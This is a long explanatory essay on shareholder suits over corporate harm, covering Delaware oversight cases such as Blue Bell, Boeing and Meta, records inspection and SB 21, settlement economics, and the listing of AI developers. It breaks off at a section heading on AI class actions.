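A company's board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, including the board's own members. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore ask the directors to bring the case, which lawyers call making a demand, or explain why asking would be futile. Under Delaware law, making a demand concedes that the board can decide fairly, so shareholders rarely make one and instead file the suit and argue futility. The judge then considers whether each director gained from the wrongdoing, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or is too close to someone who gained or faces such liability. The suit can go ahead only if at least one of these is true of at least half the directors.

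Most oversight suits end before discovery. The judge looks at the directors in office when the suit begins, so a company that has replaced most of its board since the disaster is much harder to sue. For the directors who remain, the shareholder has to allege specific facts that suggest bad faith.

A director's personal history with a defendant can leave him unable to judge impartially whether the company should sue. In 2015 three people died after eating ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose factories were contaminated with listeria bacteria. To sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on the company's behalf, a shareholder had to show that eight directors could not be impartial, and the trial judge counted only seven. The appeal depended on whether W.J. Rankin was the eighth. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981 and later made him chief financial officer,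 and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The trial judge thought Rankin independent because he had once voted against Kruse on a question of governance. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, disagreed, because suing someone is a far more serious step than voting against him.

Shareholders get their early evidence through Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if they have some credible evidence of it, and a public disaster usually provides that evidence. In 2020, after the drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen fought a request to inspect records about its opioid sales, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that shareholders need not first show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit. Hogan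 Lovells' *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Boeing Board Oversight Allegations Satisfy Caremark Standards* concludes from the suit over the 737 MAX crashes that oversight claims against directors remain extremely difficult, but that shareholders who have obtained a company's documents in advance have a real chance.

### What the boards lacked or ignored

The minutes of Blue Bell's board meetings helped the shareholder because they did not mention the company's food-safety problems. Inspectors found condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas factory in 2009 and ten violations there in 2010. The company's tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The complaint alleges that the directors heard none of this, although a manager told them in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas officials notified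 the company of positive samples, and did not discuss listeria. The company issued its first recall four days later.

The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, paid for audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that managers briefed them on operations. Strine replied that this showed only what the managers had been doing. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. He called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold little but ice cream. If directors make no effort to hear about such a subject, a judge can infer bad faith.

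The Delaware Supreme Court asked only whether the directors had tried to set up a monitoring system, not whether a better one would have caught the listeria. That standard is easy to meet, and many boards had escaped earlier suits by pointing to a committee, an auditor or a schedule of reports. But it fills a gap in the law on misleading investors, which makes it hard to sue executives who ask no questions. Directors who never ask about the company's main danger are the easiest to accuse in an oversight suit.

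Boeing makes many more products than Blue Bell, but Zurn applied the same reasoning to it in September 2021, when she allowed most of the shareholders' suit over the 737 MAX crashes to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the claim survived on both branches. Before the first crash in October 2018, the board had no system for overseeing safety. No committee was responsible for it, and the directors heard about it mainly when managers chose to raise it. In the five months between the two crashes, the directors ignored red flags. They accepted the chief executive's assurances, treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem and delayed their own investigation.

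Massey's board had a safety committee because the settlement of an earlier suit required one. Shareholders accused its directors of knowingly letting Don Blankenship, the chief executive, run the mines in defiance of safety law. A Massey subsidiary had already pleaded guilty to crimes over the fatal fire of 2006. In May 2011 Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, refused to block the sale of Massey to Alpha, but thought that the claim against the directors would survive a motion to dismiss. He wrote that directors are not loyal to a company if they act by "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". Shareholders now plead this as a separate and graver accusation than poor oversight.

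Two suits over opioid painkillers made both accusations. Federal law requires drug wholesalers to report suspicious orders and forbids pharmacists to fill prescriptions that they know have no legitimate medical purpose. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders alleged that subpoenas, lawsuits and a congressional inquiry had warned the directors that the company was missing suspicious orders. In 2015 it nevertheless adopted a screening programme that flagged fewer orders. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster thought in December 2022 that these facts would ordinarily support a claim. He dismissed the suit anyway, because a federal judge in West Virginia had found after a trial that the company had met its obligations. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit, holding that Laster should not have relied on another court's findings of fact at that stage.

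Walmart, which runs thousands of pharmacies, settled with the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2011 by promising to improve its controls on the sale of these drugs. Its shareholders alleged that the directors learned the company was breaking the promise and did too little about it. In April 2023, Laster allowed much of the case to proceed.

Neither company depended on opioids as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. *Marchand* left open how important a danger must be before a board has to watch it, and *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, notes that Delaware courts have given no clear test. At companies with several lines of business, they have called a danger "mission critical" when it affected a major one. In Walmart's case the 2011 settlement also mattered a great deal, because a board cannot easily overlook a written promise to a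 regulator, however small the business it covers.

### Boards that had heard the bad news

In February 2014 a pipe broke beneath a pond in North Carolina where Duke Energy stored coal ash, and up to 39,000 tons of ash went into the Dan River. Duke's subsidiaries later pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanours under the Clean Water Act and agreed to pay more than $100 million. Shareholders alleged that the directors had known the company's ponds were leaking illegally and, instead of having them repaired, had gone along with a plan to get a lenient settlement from a friendly state regulator. The regulator proposed a fine of about $99,000.

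In *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit against Duke Energy's directors. Managers had told the board about the problems with the coal ash ponds and what they were doing to satisfy the regulator. The majority thought the directors could have relied on those reports in good faith, and that seeking a settlement from a lenient regulator did not amount to breaking the law. Chief Justice Strine, the only dissenter, thought the complaint supported an inference that Duke's strategy, with the board's approval, was to violate environmental law while using its political influence to avoid the consequences.

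The dissent is persuasive about the company's motives. A legal settlement with a captured regulator can leave a river as polluted as an illegal discharge does. But the shareholders had to show what the directors believed, and directors who have seen a plan for dealing with the regulator can say they believed in it.

SolarWinds, whose software many companies and government agencies use to manage their networks, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the compromised updates. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity, and according to the complaint neither reported to the full board on the subject in the two years before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the shareholders' suit against the directors in September 2022, and the Delaware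 Supreme Court affirmed his decision the next year.

Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he did not treat a poor reporting system as the absence of one. The company had also been the victim of a crime, and the shareholders could not identify a law that the directors had let it break. He considered how much to spend on keeping criminals out a matter of business risk, which is for directors to judge. He thought neglecting such a risk could amount to bad faith in an extreme case, but he noted that no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis alone.

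After a panel blew out of a Boeing MAX 9 in January 2024, pension funds sued the company's directors in another case before Zurn. The panel was a door plug, which fills an unused exit. Investigators found that factory workers had removed it for a repair, made no record of the removal and refitted it without its bolts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, listed 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

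By then Boeing had the structure it lacked in 2018. Under the settlement of the first suit, it had created a safety committee of independent directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The pension funds described the resulting reports over 95 pages of their complaint and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Boeing's lawyers replied that calling everything a red flag made the term meaningless.

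Zurn found that many of the reports were about ordinary business problems, such as inexperienced workers and late parts. Others were about debris left in aircraft or badly controlled tools, but the funds had not alleged that either problem was connected to the door plug. The reports closest to the accident gave the directors too little information. The directors knew that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices, but the funds had not shown that the directors knew the notices concerned missing records of removed parts.

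She also worried that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Directors who feared that would ask for fewer reports.

Zurn's treatment of false or mistaken paperwork is more debatable. In reports to the board, Boeing had rated the certification of unfinished or faulty work as a serious compliance risk, and in 2023 managers admitted that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Another judge might have called three years of such reports a red flag. Zurn saw that managers kept looking for causes and adding training, and the law presumes that directors who leave such work to managers do so in good faith. The directors also had no duty to ask what the FAA's notices were about, although the answer might have led them to the missing records.

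### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Delaware judges describe legal compliance as clear-cut and business risk as a matter of degree. A judge can tell whether directors knowingly tolerated an illegal act, but is poorly placed to decide, years later, whether they took too much risk. In the leading example, Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages. They said the board had ignored plain signs of trouble in the housing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the signs concerned the bank's investments, not any violation of the law.

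The plant described earlier has a one-in-200 chance of a serious accident, and most of the cost would fall on the public. If no law forbids the company to run the plant as it is, directors who study the danger and carry on have made a business decision, and a judge will leave it alone. But if a regulation requires a relief valve, and the directors know the plant lacks one and decide not to install it, they have breached their duty of loyalty, even if the fine is trivial and the valve would make little difference to the danger.

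Some economists would see nothing disloyal in leaving the valve out. If it costs $10 million, and a company without one has a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million, so breaking the law saves the company $8 million on average. In the 1980s the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty shows how much Congress cares about obedience. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, wrote that this reasoning might pass in an economics course but "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law".

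The directors' duty therefore reinforces existing laws and regulations but adds little where there are none. A board that knows its product could kill thousands of people in a way that no law yet addresses is in much the same position as the SolarWinds board. It should have some way of hearing about the danger, but what to do about it is largely the board's decision.

The line between taking a business risk and breaking the law is less clear in practice than the judges' phrases suggest. Many safety laws require only what is reasonable or practicable, so one decision can do both. The pension funds in the second Boeing suit argued that the company's production schedule was too fast to meet safely and lawfully. Zurn treated the monthly targets as a business decision because the funds did not allege that the targets themselves broke any law, and because Boeing had postponed increases when problems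 arose. If the funds had found a document in which managers told the directors that the schedule could be met only by skipping required inspections, the case would have looked much more like Massey's.

### Fewer records to inspect

Such a document is now harder to find. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left Delaware or threatened to, the state passed SB 21, which limits the records shareholders can inspect. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must be specifically related to the purpose. The law lists what a company has to produce, mainly formal records such as board minutes and the materials directors received for board meetings. If formal records are missing, the court can order the company to produce an equivalent. To get anything outside the list, a shareholder must show a compelling need, supported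 by clear and convincing evidence, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*.

The new limits would have made little difference to the Blue Bell case, which depended on what the formal minutes left out. They matter more when shareholders allege that directors ignored a warning, because warnings often arrive informally. The first Boeing suit used emails in which the chief executive reassured the board after the Indonesian crash. A shareholder bringing a similar suit today would have to give a judge strong reasons for needing those emails without having seen them.

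Other parts of SB 21 protect deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if the company follows certain procedures. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a shareholder challenged a $117 million deal of this kind at an energy company. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, the court found these protections constitutional and held that the legislature could apply them to deals made before the law passed.

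The Delaware Supreme Court considered only sections 1 and 3 of SB 21, according to Hicks Johnson's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Statutory Safe Harbors for Conflict‑of‑Interest and Controller Transactions*, so the title of Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* is broader than the ruling. The bill's limits on inspection, which are in section 2, apply, but the court did not consider them.

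### The shareholders of one company

Strine wrote in *Marchand* that the shareholders' losses mattered less than the three deaths. But the suit was about the losses, because Blue Bell's directors owed their duty to the company. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to widen that duty. His 2022 suit did not depend on a broken law or on any damage to Meta.

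McRitchie relied on newspaper reports of leaked internal documents. Meta's researchers had found that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. A change to the Facebook algorithm had encouraged people to use the site more while making it, in the words of one internal memo, "an angrier place". In 2022, Meta's board opposed shareholder proposals about such harms, citing $5 billion of spending on safety. The company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. McRitchie said these choices enriched Meta by harming the wider economy.

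McRitchie then argued that this harm fell on Meta's own shareholders. Sensible investors spread their money across many companies, so over time their returns depend more on the economy than on any one company. He reasoned that if directors owe duties to "stockholders", and stockholders are typically diversified, directors should manage the company in the interests of diversified investors, and so avoid harming the economy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had about $67.6 billion in Meta shares and voting control. McRitchie argued that this gave Zuckerberg a conflict of interest, because he gained when Meta prospered at everyone else's expense.

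An index fund could make the same complaint about the plant in the earlier example, where most of the fund's loss came through its shares in other companies. McRitchie wanted the directors to count that kind of loss too. He suggested that Delaware could start with a pilot programme for companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He reasoned that when Delaware judges say directors owe duties to the corporation and "its" stockholders, they mean that corporation's stockholders as investors in that corporation. In his view, the point was so basic that no judge had needed to spell it out, and only the Delaware Supreme Court or the legislature could change it. He also found little support for McRitchie's argument in the academic writing behind it. Some scholars had assumed that shareholders diversify without arguing that directors' duties should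 reflect this, one had withdrawn an earlier endorsement of the idea, and another had argued against it.

Laster took the harm to outsiders more seriously, but doubted that diversified investors would protect the public well. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in every competitor in an industry would profit if they all cut output and raised prices, at the public's expense. People who cannot agree as voters on what to do about social harms are also unlikely to agree as shareholders.

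He thought legislators should deal with pollution and similar harms through regulation, taxes and liability. Delaware has about a million people and cannot force any company to incorporate there, so companies could leave if it tried to regulate the whole country's businesses through directors' duties. A company that wants to serve diversified investors can say so in its charter, or become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests.

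The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of Delaware law, but the alternatives it offers are weaker than they sound. A charter amendment normally needs the board's approval before shareholders can vote on it, and Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta. McRitchie could not choose such a charter for Meta, as founders can for a new company. Relying on outside regulation also assumes that large companies do not shape it. Strine once urged critics to seek stronger regulation instead of reinterpreting directors' duties, but Laster acknowledged in a footnote that since leaving the bench Strine has become more sympathetic to those who want to change corporate law.

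Laster wrote that directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. But if they decide that the harm is lawful and good for business, a shareholder cannot make them stop it.

### Shell's climate strategy

In English law, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders and, in doing so, to have regard to the company's impact on the community and the environment, among other things. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's eleven directors in London in February 2023, alleging that their plans for moving away from fossil fuels were inadequate.

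ClientEarth avoided McRitchie's difficulty by arguing that the weak strategy would harm Shell itself, which could be left with assets that nobody wanted. It could also accuse the directors of simple negligence, because English law, unlike Delaware's, does not let companies excuse directors from liability for it. An English shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim, but does not have to show that half the board is compromised.

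In May 2023, and again in July after a hearing, Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission to continue its claim against Shell's directors. He held that the law left the directors to weigh climate risk against everything else that affected Shell, and that ClientEarth had not shown that no reasonable board could have struck the same balance. He also found that there was no agreed method for a company like Shell to reach its target of net zero emissions. He doubted that ClientEarth, a charity with 27 shares, was suing for the benefit of Shell's members rather than to advance its own policy.

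ClientEarth came closest to alleging law-breaking when it cited a 2021 Dutch court order that required Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. Trower answered that directors have no separate duty under English law to make sure the company obeys a foreign court, and that the order left Shell to decide how to comply. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2023.

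## What the suits deliver, and to whom

ClientEarth wanted a court to change Shell's plans, but American shareholders who sue after a disaster usually want money. When they settle, money from the company and its insurers goes to shareholders, lawyers or the company itself. The people the company hurt receive nothing from the settlement and benefit only if the threat of such suits makes companies more careful.

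### Why these suits do well

The fullest evidence on what investors win is Strauss's study of class actions from 2010 to 2015. She read almost 500 complaints from a Stanford database, leaving out suits against financial, service and utility companies. After she set aside 88 challenges to mergers, 399 suits remained, of which 66 were event-driven. The event-driven suits were dismissed less often than the others and brought in $24.3 million on average, compared with $7.2 million for the rest.

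Those averages count a dismissed suit as zero. Event-driven suits that settled averaged $38.2 million. The other suits that settled averaged about $16 million, assuming that every one the judges did not dismiss went on to settle. Company size explains some of the difference, since the companies in event-driven suits had average assets of $29.6 billion, compared with $8 billion for the rest. But after Strauss controlled for company size, the court, the type of lead plaintiff and several other factors, event-driven suits were still about 20 percentage points less likely to be dismissed.

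Her explanation is that others have already investigated. In 71 percent of the event-driven suits, the complaint cited an investigation by an agency other than the SEC, such as the drug or car-safety regulator, and no SEC investigation. Fewer than 5 percent of the other complaints did so. These agencies publish facts that investors could not otherwise get before discovery.

Strauss tested this by sorting the suits by type of investigation instead of type of victim, and got similar results. Judges may be responding to the published facts or to something else about disasters, and the test cannot separate these explanations very well because 47 of the 62 suits in the investigation group were also event-driven. Two plaintiffs' lawyers, Daniel Barenbaum and Michael Dark, suggest that a disaster leaves many employees who can describe what went wrong, while only a few finance executives may know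 about an accounting fraud.

Kevin LaCroix, who reported the lawyers' argument in The D&O Diary, doubts that the pattern lasted. He expects that a study of later years would find many more event-driven suits and a higher dismissal rate. He noted that investors had filed nearly 70 suits connected with the coronavirus pandemic by 2023, and that judges had dismissed almost all of those they had ruled on, except some against companies that said they were developing vaccines. The sample is also mostly about health care, with 44 event-driven suits over drugs, medical devices and other health care and only eight over the environment, half of which judges dismissed.

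### Investors, regulators and victims

Strauss also searched court filings and press reports for what the same companies had paid regulators and the people they had harmed. For this comparison she added two suits over shareholder votes, for a total of 68.

| Who took action | Number of cases | Cases in which they recovered money | Average recovery | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 68 | 42 | $38.2 million | $11 million |
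| Regulators | 60 | 30 | $1.15 billion | $60 million |
| Direct victims | 45 | 28 | $849 million | $153 million |

Shareholders collected in more cases than anyone else, but multiplying the average recoveries by the number of recoveries gives them about $1.6 billion out of $60 billion, or less than 3 percent. Their true share is probably lower, because many companies settle privately with victims.

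BP was one of the companies in the sample. It paid $175 million to the class of investors who bought during the spill. It paid another $525 million, which also went to investors, to settle the SEC's claims that it had understated the flow of oil. In 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government and five Gulf states $20.8 billion. A separate settlement with businesses and residents eventually cost much more than BP's first estimate of $7.8 billion. Investors received little more than 1 percent of what the spill cost the company.

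In other cases shareholders received more than the people who were harmed, at least in the sums that are public. After Alpha bought Massey, it agreed with federal prosecutors to pay $46.5 million, or $1.5 million for each of the 29 miners who died at Upper Big Branch and the two who were injured. Massey's investors received $265 million. The families also settled their own suits for confidential amounts, so outsiders can't make the full comparison. Signet, the jewellery company, paid its shareholders $240 million in 2020. Two years later it agreed to pay $175 million to about 68,000 women who had accused it of discrimination in pay and promotion.

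In 15 of the 68 suits Strauss studied, the shareholders' settlement was the only money the company paid. One was against Invacare, a medical equipment maker. According to the complaint, the company had ignored repeated warnings from the drug regulator about problems including hospital beds that caught fire and suffocated patients. Strauss found no suit by patients, but the shareholders recovered $11 million.

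Cases like Invacare's are the best argument that these suits punish conduct that would otherwise go unpunished. But where neither regulators nor victims collected anything, the median shareholder settlement was only $3.2 million. A company might pay that much to settle a weak claim, since fighting it could cost more.

### Shareholders paying shareholders

The standard objection to securities class actions is that they are circular, because a company's current shareholders in effect pay for its settlements and some of them also receive the money. Insurance spreads the cost, but the company buys the insurance with its shareholders' money.

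Suppose a company lies to investors and pays $40 million to settle the resulting class action, and the lawyers take a quarter of it, leaving $30 million for the investors. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of the company bears $400,000 of the cost. If it bought all its shares before the lie, it gets nothing back. If it bought them afterwards, it might receive much more than $400,000. A fund that holds 1 percent of every company and accounts for 1 percent of all purchases will gain from some settlements and lose from others. On average, it pays $400,000 and gets back $300,000 for a settlement of this size, and the difference goes to the lawyers.

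Fees in real cases are about this large. The investors' lawyers received nearly $67 million, or 19 percent, of the $350 million Alphabet paid to settle the suit over the fault in Google+, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024).

Pension funds, which made up about 85 percent of the institutions leading the event-driven suits Strauss studied, have a reasonable case for claiming. No fund buys and sells in exactly average proportions, and one that bought a large holding just after the lie has suffered a real loss. A fund that refuses to claim still bears its share of the cost when other investors claim. So each fund is better off claiming, even if all of them together would be better off without the suits.

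The funds' interest in the underlying harm is less clear. Strauss cites research finding that public pension funds are the institutions least likely to vote for shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters. Such proposals might prevent some of the harm that the funds later sue over.

The other defence is that settlements might deter lying, just as fines deter speeding whoever receives the money. But drivers pay their own speeding fines, whereas executives hardly ever contribute to securities settlements. Insurers could discourage misconduct by charging careless companies more, but *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's 2010 study of the insurance market, found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. The people who ran Massey had more to fear from prosecutors. A judge sent Don Blankenship to prison for a year for conspiring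 to violate mine-safety standards.

Strauss raises the more cynical possibility that class actions might make shareholders more tolerant of harm to others. Cutting corners on safety raises profits if nobody notices, and if somebody does, the shareholders can recover part of their losses. But the suits are poor insurance, because they return too little for a sensible shareholder to want a company to risk a disaster. Massey's investors recovered less than a tenth of the $3 billion that the company's shares had lost by July 2010. BP's class settlement was a tiny fraction of the roughly $100 billion its shares lost in the first two months of the spill. Investors who had bought before the deception began got nothing in either case.

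### What directors' settlements buy

A derivative settlement avoids some of the circularity because the money goes to the company, usually from the directors' insurers. Delaware law does not let a company reimburse its directors for settling a suit brought on its behalf, so companies buy insurance that covers the directors directly. Many of these policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing if a court establishes it in a final ruling. Both sides have a strong reason to settle before a judge rules on whether the directors acted in bad faith, because a finding against them could leave the shareholders trying to collect from the directors personally.

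Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million, Walmart's opioid case for $123 million and the first Boeing case for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety, to publish an annual safety report and to create an ombudsperson for employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf.

The Meta suit went further and reached trial. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of letting Facebook break a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They also said the board had overpaid in its $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the suit as the first to reach trial on *Caremark* claims. The two sides settled on July 17, 2025, the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg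 was due to testify.

The insurers paid $190 million, about 3 percent of the $7 billion or more that the shareholders had sought, according to Insurance Journal. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reported that the shareholders' lawyers would ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement, plus $4.8 million in expenses. If the lawyers got the full amount, Meta would keep about $128 million, less than 3 percent of what it had paid the FTC. The Facebook users whose data was improperly shared got none of the settlement, though they had won $725 million from the company in a separate class action.

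Meta also agreed to change some of its rules. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), a board committee will receive summaries of privacy problems every quarter, and Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether a director has a conflict of interest. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously. These changes may help privacy a little, but Zuckerberg still controls the shareholders' vote and so chooses the directors on the committee.

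### Half a billion dollars of compliance

In 2025, Alphabet's directors settled a suit in which shareholders sought money for the company over its alleged monopolies in search, advertising and its app store. Alphabet promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board committee on risk. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) ranked it among the largest derivative settlements ever, but noted that the money appeared to come from Alphabet itself.

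The judge, Rita Lin, was sceptical too. Her *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) pointed out that Alphabet had promised to spend a total of $500 million, not an additional $500 million, and asked how much it had been planning to spend anyway. Alphabet's *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) said the company could not give a precise figure because it did not track such spending centrally. It conceded that Alphabet had begun some of the reforms after the suit was filed but before the settlement, and might have adopted some of them without a suit. It argued that the settlement was still useful because the company could no longer change its mind. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so the promised $50 million a year equals about 75 minutes of revenue.

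Lin also asked why this kind of settlement fit the complaint. The shareholders had alleged that the directors knew about the red flags and ignored them because insiders controlled the board, yet the new committee was designed to make sure the board heard about red flags. Scott+Scott, writing for the shareholders, answered in its *Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that direct and regular oversight would help the board engage with future warnings. That might be true of directors who had been badly informed, but it doesn't address directors who didn't want to act.

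Lin approved the settlement in September and awarded the lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they had requested (Eslinger 2025, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*). The US District Court for the Northern District of California had first ordered them to say how many of their hours they had spent on documents from other people's lawsuits. The court can still enforce the reforms (Bloomberg Law 2025, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*), so they have more force than an ordinary corporate promise.

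An earlier set of derivative suits against Alphabet's directors did more for the people directly affected. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020) describes allegations that the company had given multimillion-dollar severance awards to male executives accused of assaulting female employees. Under the settlement, Alphabet stopped forcing employees to take harassment complaints to private arbitration and limited its use of confidentiality agreements, changes that employees could use even if they had never owned shares.

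### What becomes public

The severance suits also made information public. One complaint, which a court unsealed in 2019, quoted board records showing that Google had agreed to pay as much as $45 million to Amit Singhal, its former head of search. He had left after an employee accused him of harassment, which he denied.

Victims, journalists and regulators can use information that a shareholder suit makes public. The Meta shareholders obtained 33,888 pages of company records before they filed their main complaint, and later questioned 26 witnesses under oath. The notice of the settlement attached both sides' pre-trial briefs, which anyone can read. But companies usually hand over documents on condition that they stay confidential, and suits settle before most of the evidence is heard in court. In event-driven cases, information mostly passes from regulators to the shareholders' lawyers instead.

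### Whether companies change

Few researchers have studied whether companies treat the public better after their shareholders sue. The question is hard to answer because disasters are rare. Suppose each of the 66 companies in Strauss's event-driven suits had a 0.5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. Together they would have about three accidents over the next ten years. If the suits halved the risk, they would have one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Regulators and victims were also putting pressure on most of these companies, so even a clear improvement might have nothing to do with the shareholders.

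Researchers therefore tend to measure things that every company has, such as a board. In *Institutional Monitoring Through Shareholder Litigation*, a 2010 study of suits filed between 1996 and 2005, Agnes Cheng and colleagues found that boards became more independent after a suit led by an institution than after one led by an individual. Board independence is a weak stand-in for safety, though. Almost all of Boeing's directors were independent when the 737 MAX crashed.

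Another approach is to study changes in the law. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began to require shareholders to make a demand on the board before any derivative suit, which made such suits much harder to bring. A 2018 study by Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere, and found that those in the 23 states published more forecasts and longer discussions of their business after the threat of suits fell. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns what companies tell investors. Strauss also cites a 2022 paper by Stefano Cassella and Antonino Emanuele Rizzo, which used the turnover of federal judges in a similar way and found that a stronger right to sue lowered the value of companies' shares. Safety measures can also lower share value, so this result does not show whether the public was better or worse off.

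Individual cases are discouraging. Massey's safety committee, created by a settlement, did not prevent the explosion at Upper Big Branch. Boeing had carried out its settlement reforms when the panel blew out of the MAX 9, and those reforms then helped its directors defeat the second suit. These two cases were chosen because something went wrong again, and accidents that a safety committee prevents don't make the news, so the cases cannot show that reforms never work. But they do show that a board can have the committee, the reports and the meetings and still miss the danger.

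### Reasons to say less

A company can protect itself from a Rule 10b-5 suit by admitting what it is doing. If it tells investors that its plant is leaking poison into a river, people who buy shares afterwards cannot say that it deceived them, even if the leak continues for years. The admission may still help the people living along the river, because they and the regulator will learn about the leak. But a company that expects this can avoid both the suit and the discovery of the leak by saying nothing about its plants.

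Specific claims about safety are also easier to sue over than vague ones. Strauss quotes Langevoort, who calls a company's best response "gamesmanship or stone-cold silence". The 2018 study of disclosure fits this, since companies became more forthcoming when they had less to fear from a suit.

Candid internal discussion carries a similar risk. Google's chat system used to delete many employees' messages after a day unless they chose to keep them, and in 2023 a federal judge found that the company had failed to preserve messages it should have kept as evidence in an antitrust case. Alphabet changed the policy while it was negotiating with the derivative plaintiffs, so here a shareholder suit may have helped to preserve evidence.

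Oversight claims create the opposite incentive, because directors are most at risk of liability when they have made no effort to learn about a central risk. Together, the two kinds of suit give companies a reason to tell their boards a great deal about safety while saying very little about it in public.

Strauss would change this by making companies disclose more. They would have to tell investors how likely a catastrophe was and how they had estimated this, and report on their environmental and social record in measurable terms. Investors could then sue over false figures. Estimates of rare events are often badly wrong, so she thinks Congress or the SEC might have to protect companies that made them in good faith.

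She made the proposal in 2022, two years before *Macquarie*. Since that ruling, usually only the SEC would be able to act against a company that simply left out the required figure.

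## Shareholder suits over AI so far

Investors have begun to bring these claims against companies that make or use artificial intelligence. Most accuse a company of exaggerating how good its AI is or how much money it will bring in. A few concern AI that injured or might have injured people, and the most informative of those are about self-driving cars.

### Which AI developers have public shareholders

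Four of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly traded shares. Alphabet and Meta have been public for many years. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, listed in June 2026 on terms that send shareholders' disputes to arbitration. Anthropic listed on November 19, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price that day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Microsoft, which is publicly traded, has invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

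Rule 10b-5 covers private shares too, so an investor in OpenAI could sue over a lie. But private shares have no efficient market, so the presumption of reliance from *Basic v. Levinson* does not apply. Each investor has to prove that it relied on a particular statement, which makes a class action very difficult. A large fund can sue alone, because it will usually have kept the slides and emails that persuaded it to invest. In 2016, for example, the hedge fund Partner Fund Management sued the blood-testing company Theranos over an investment of about $96 million, and Theranos settled the next year.

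Investors who buy in a private funding round cannot sue under Section 11, because the company files no registration statement. Anthropic's listing opened it to class actions under both laws, including Section 11 claims over its prospectus. Shareholders can bring oversight claims whether or not a company is listed, and Blue Bell was private when its shareholder sued.

### What the class actions are about

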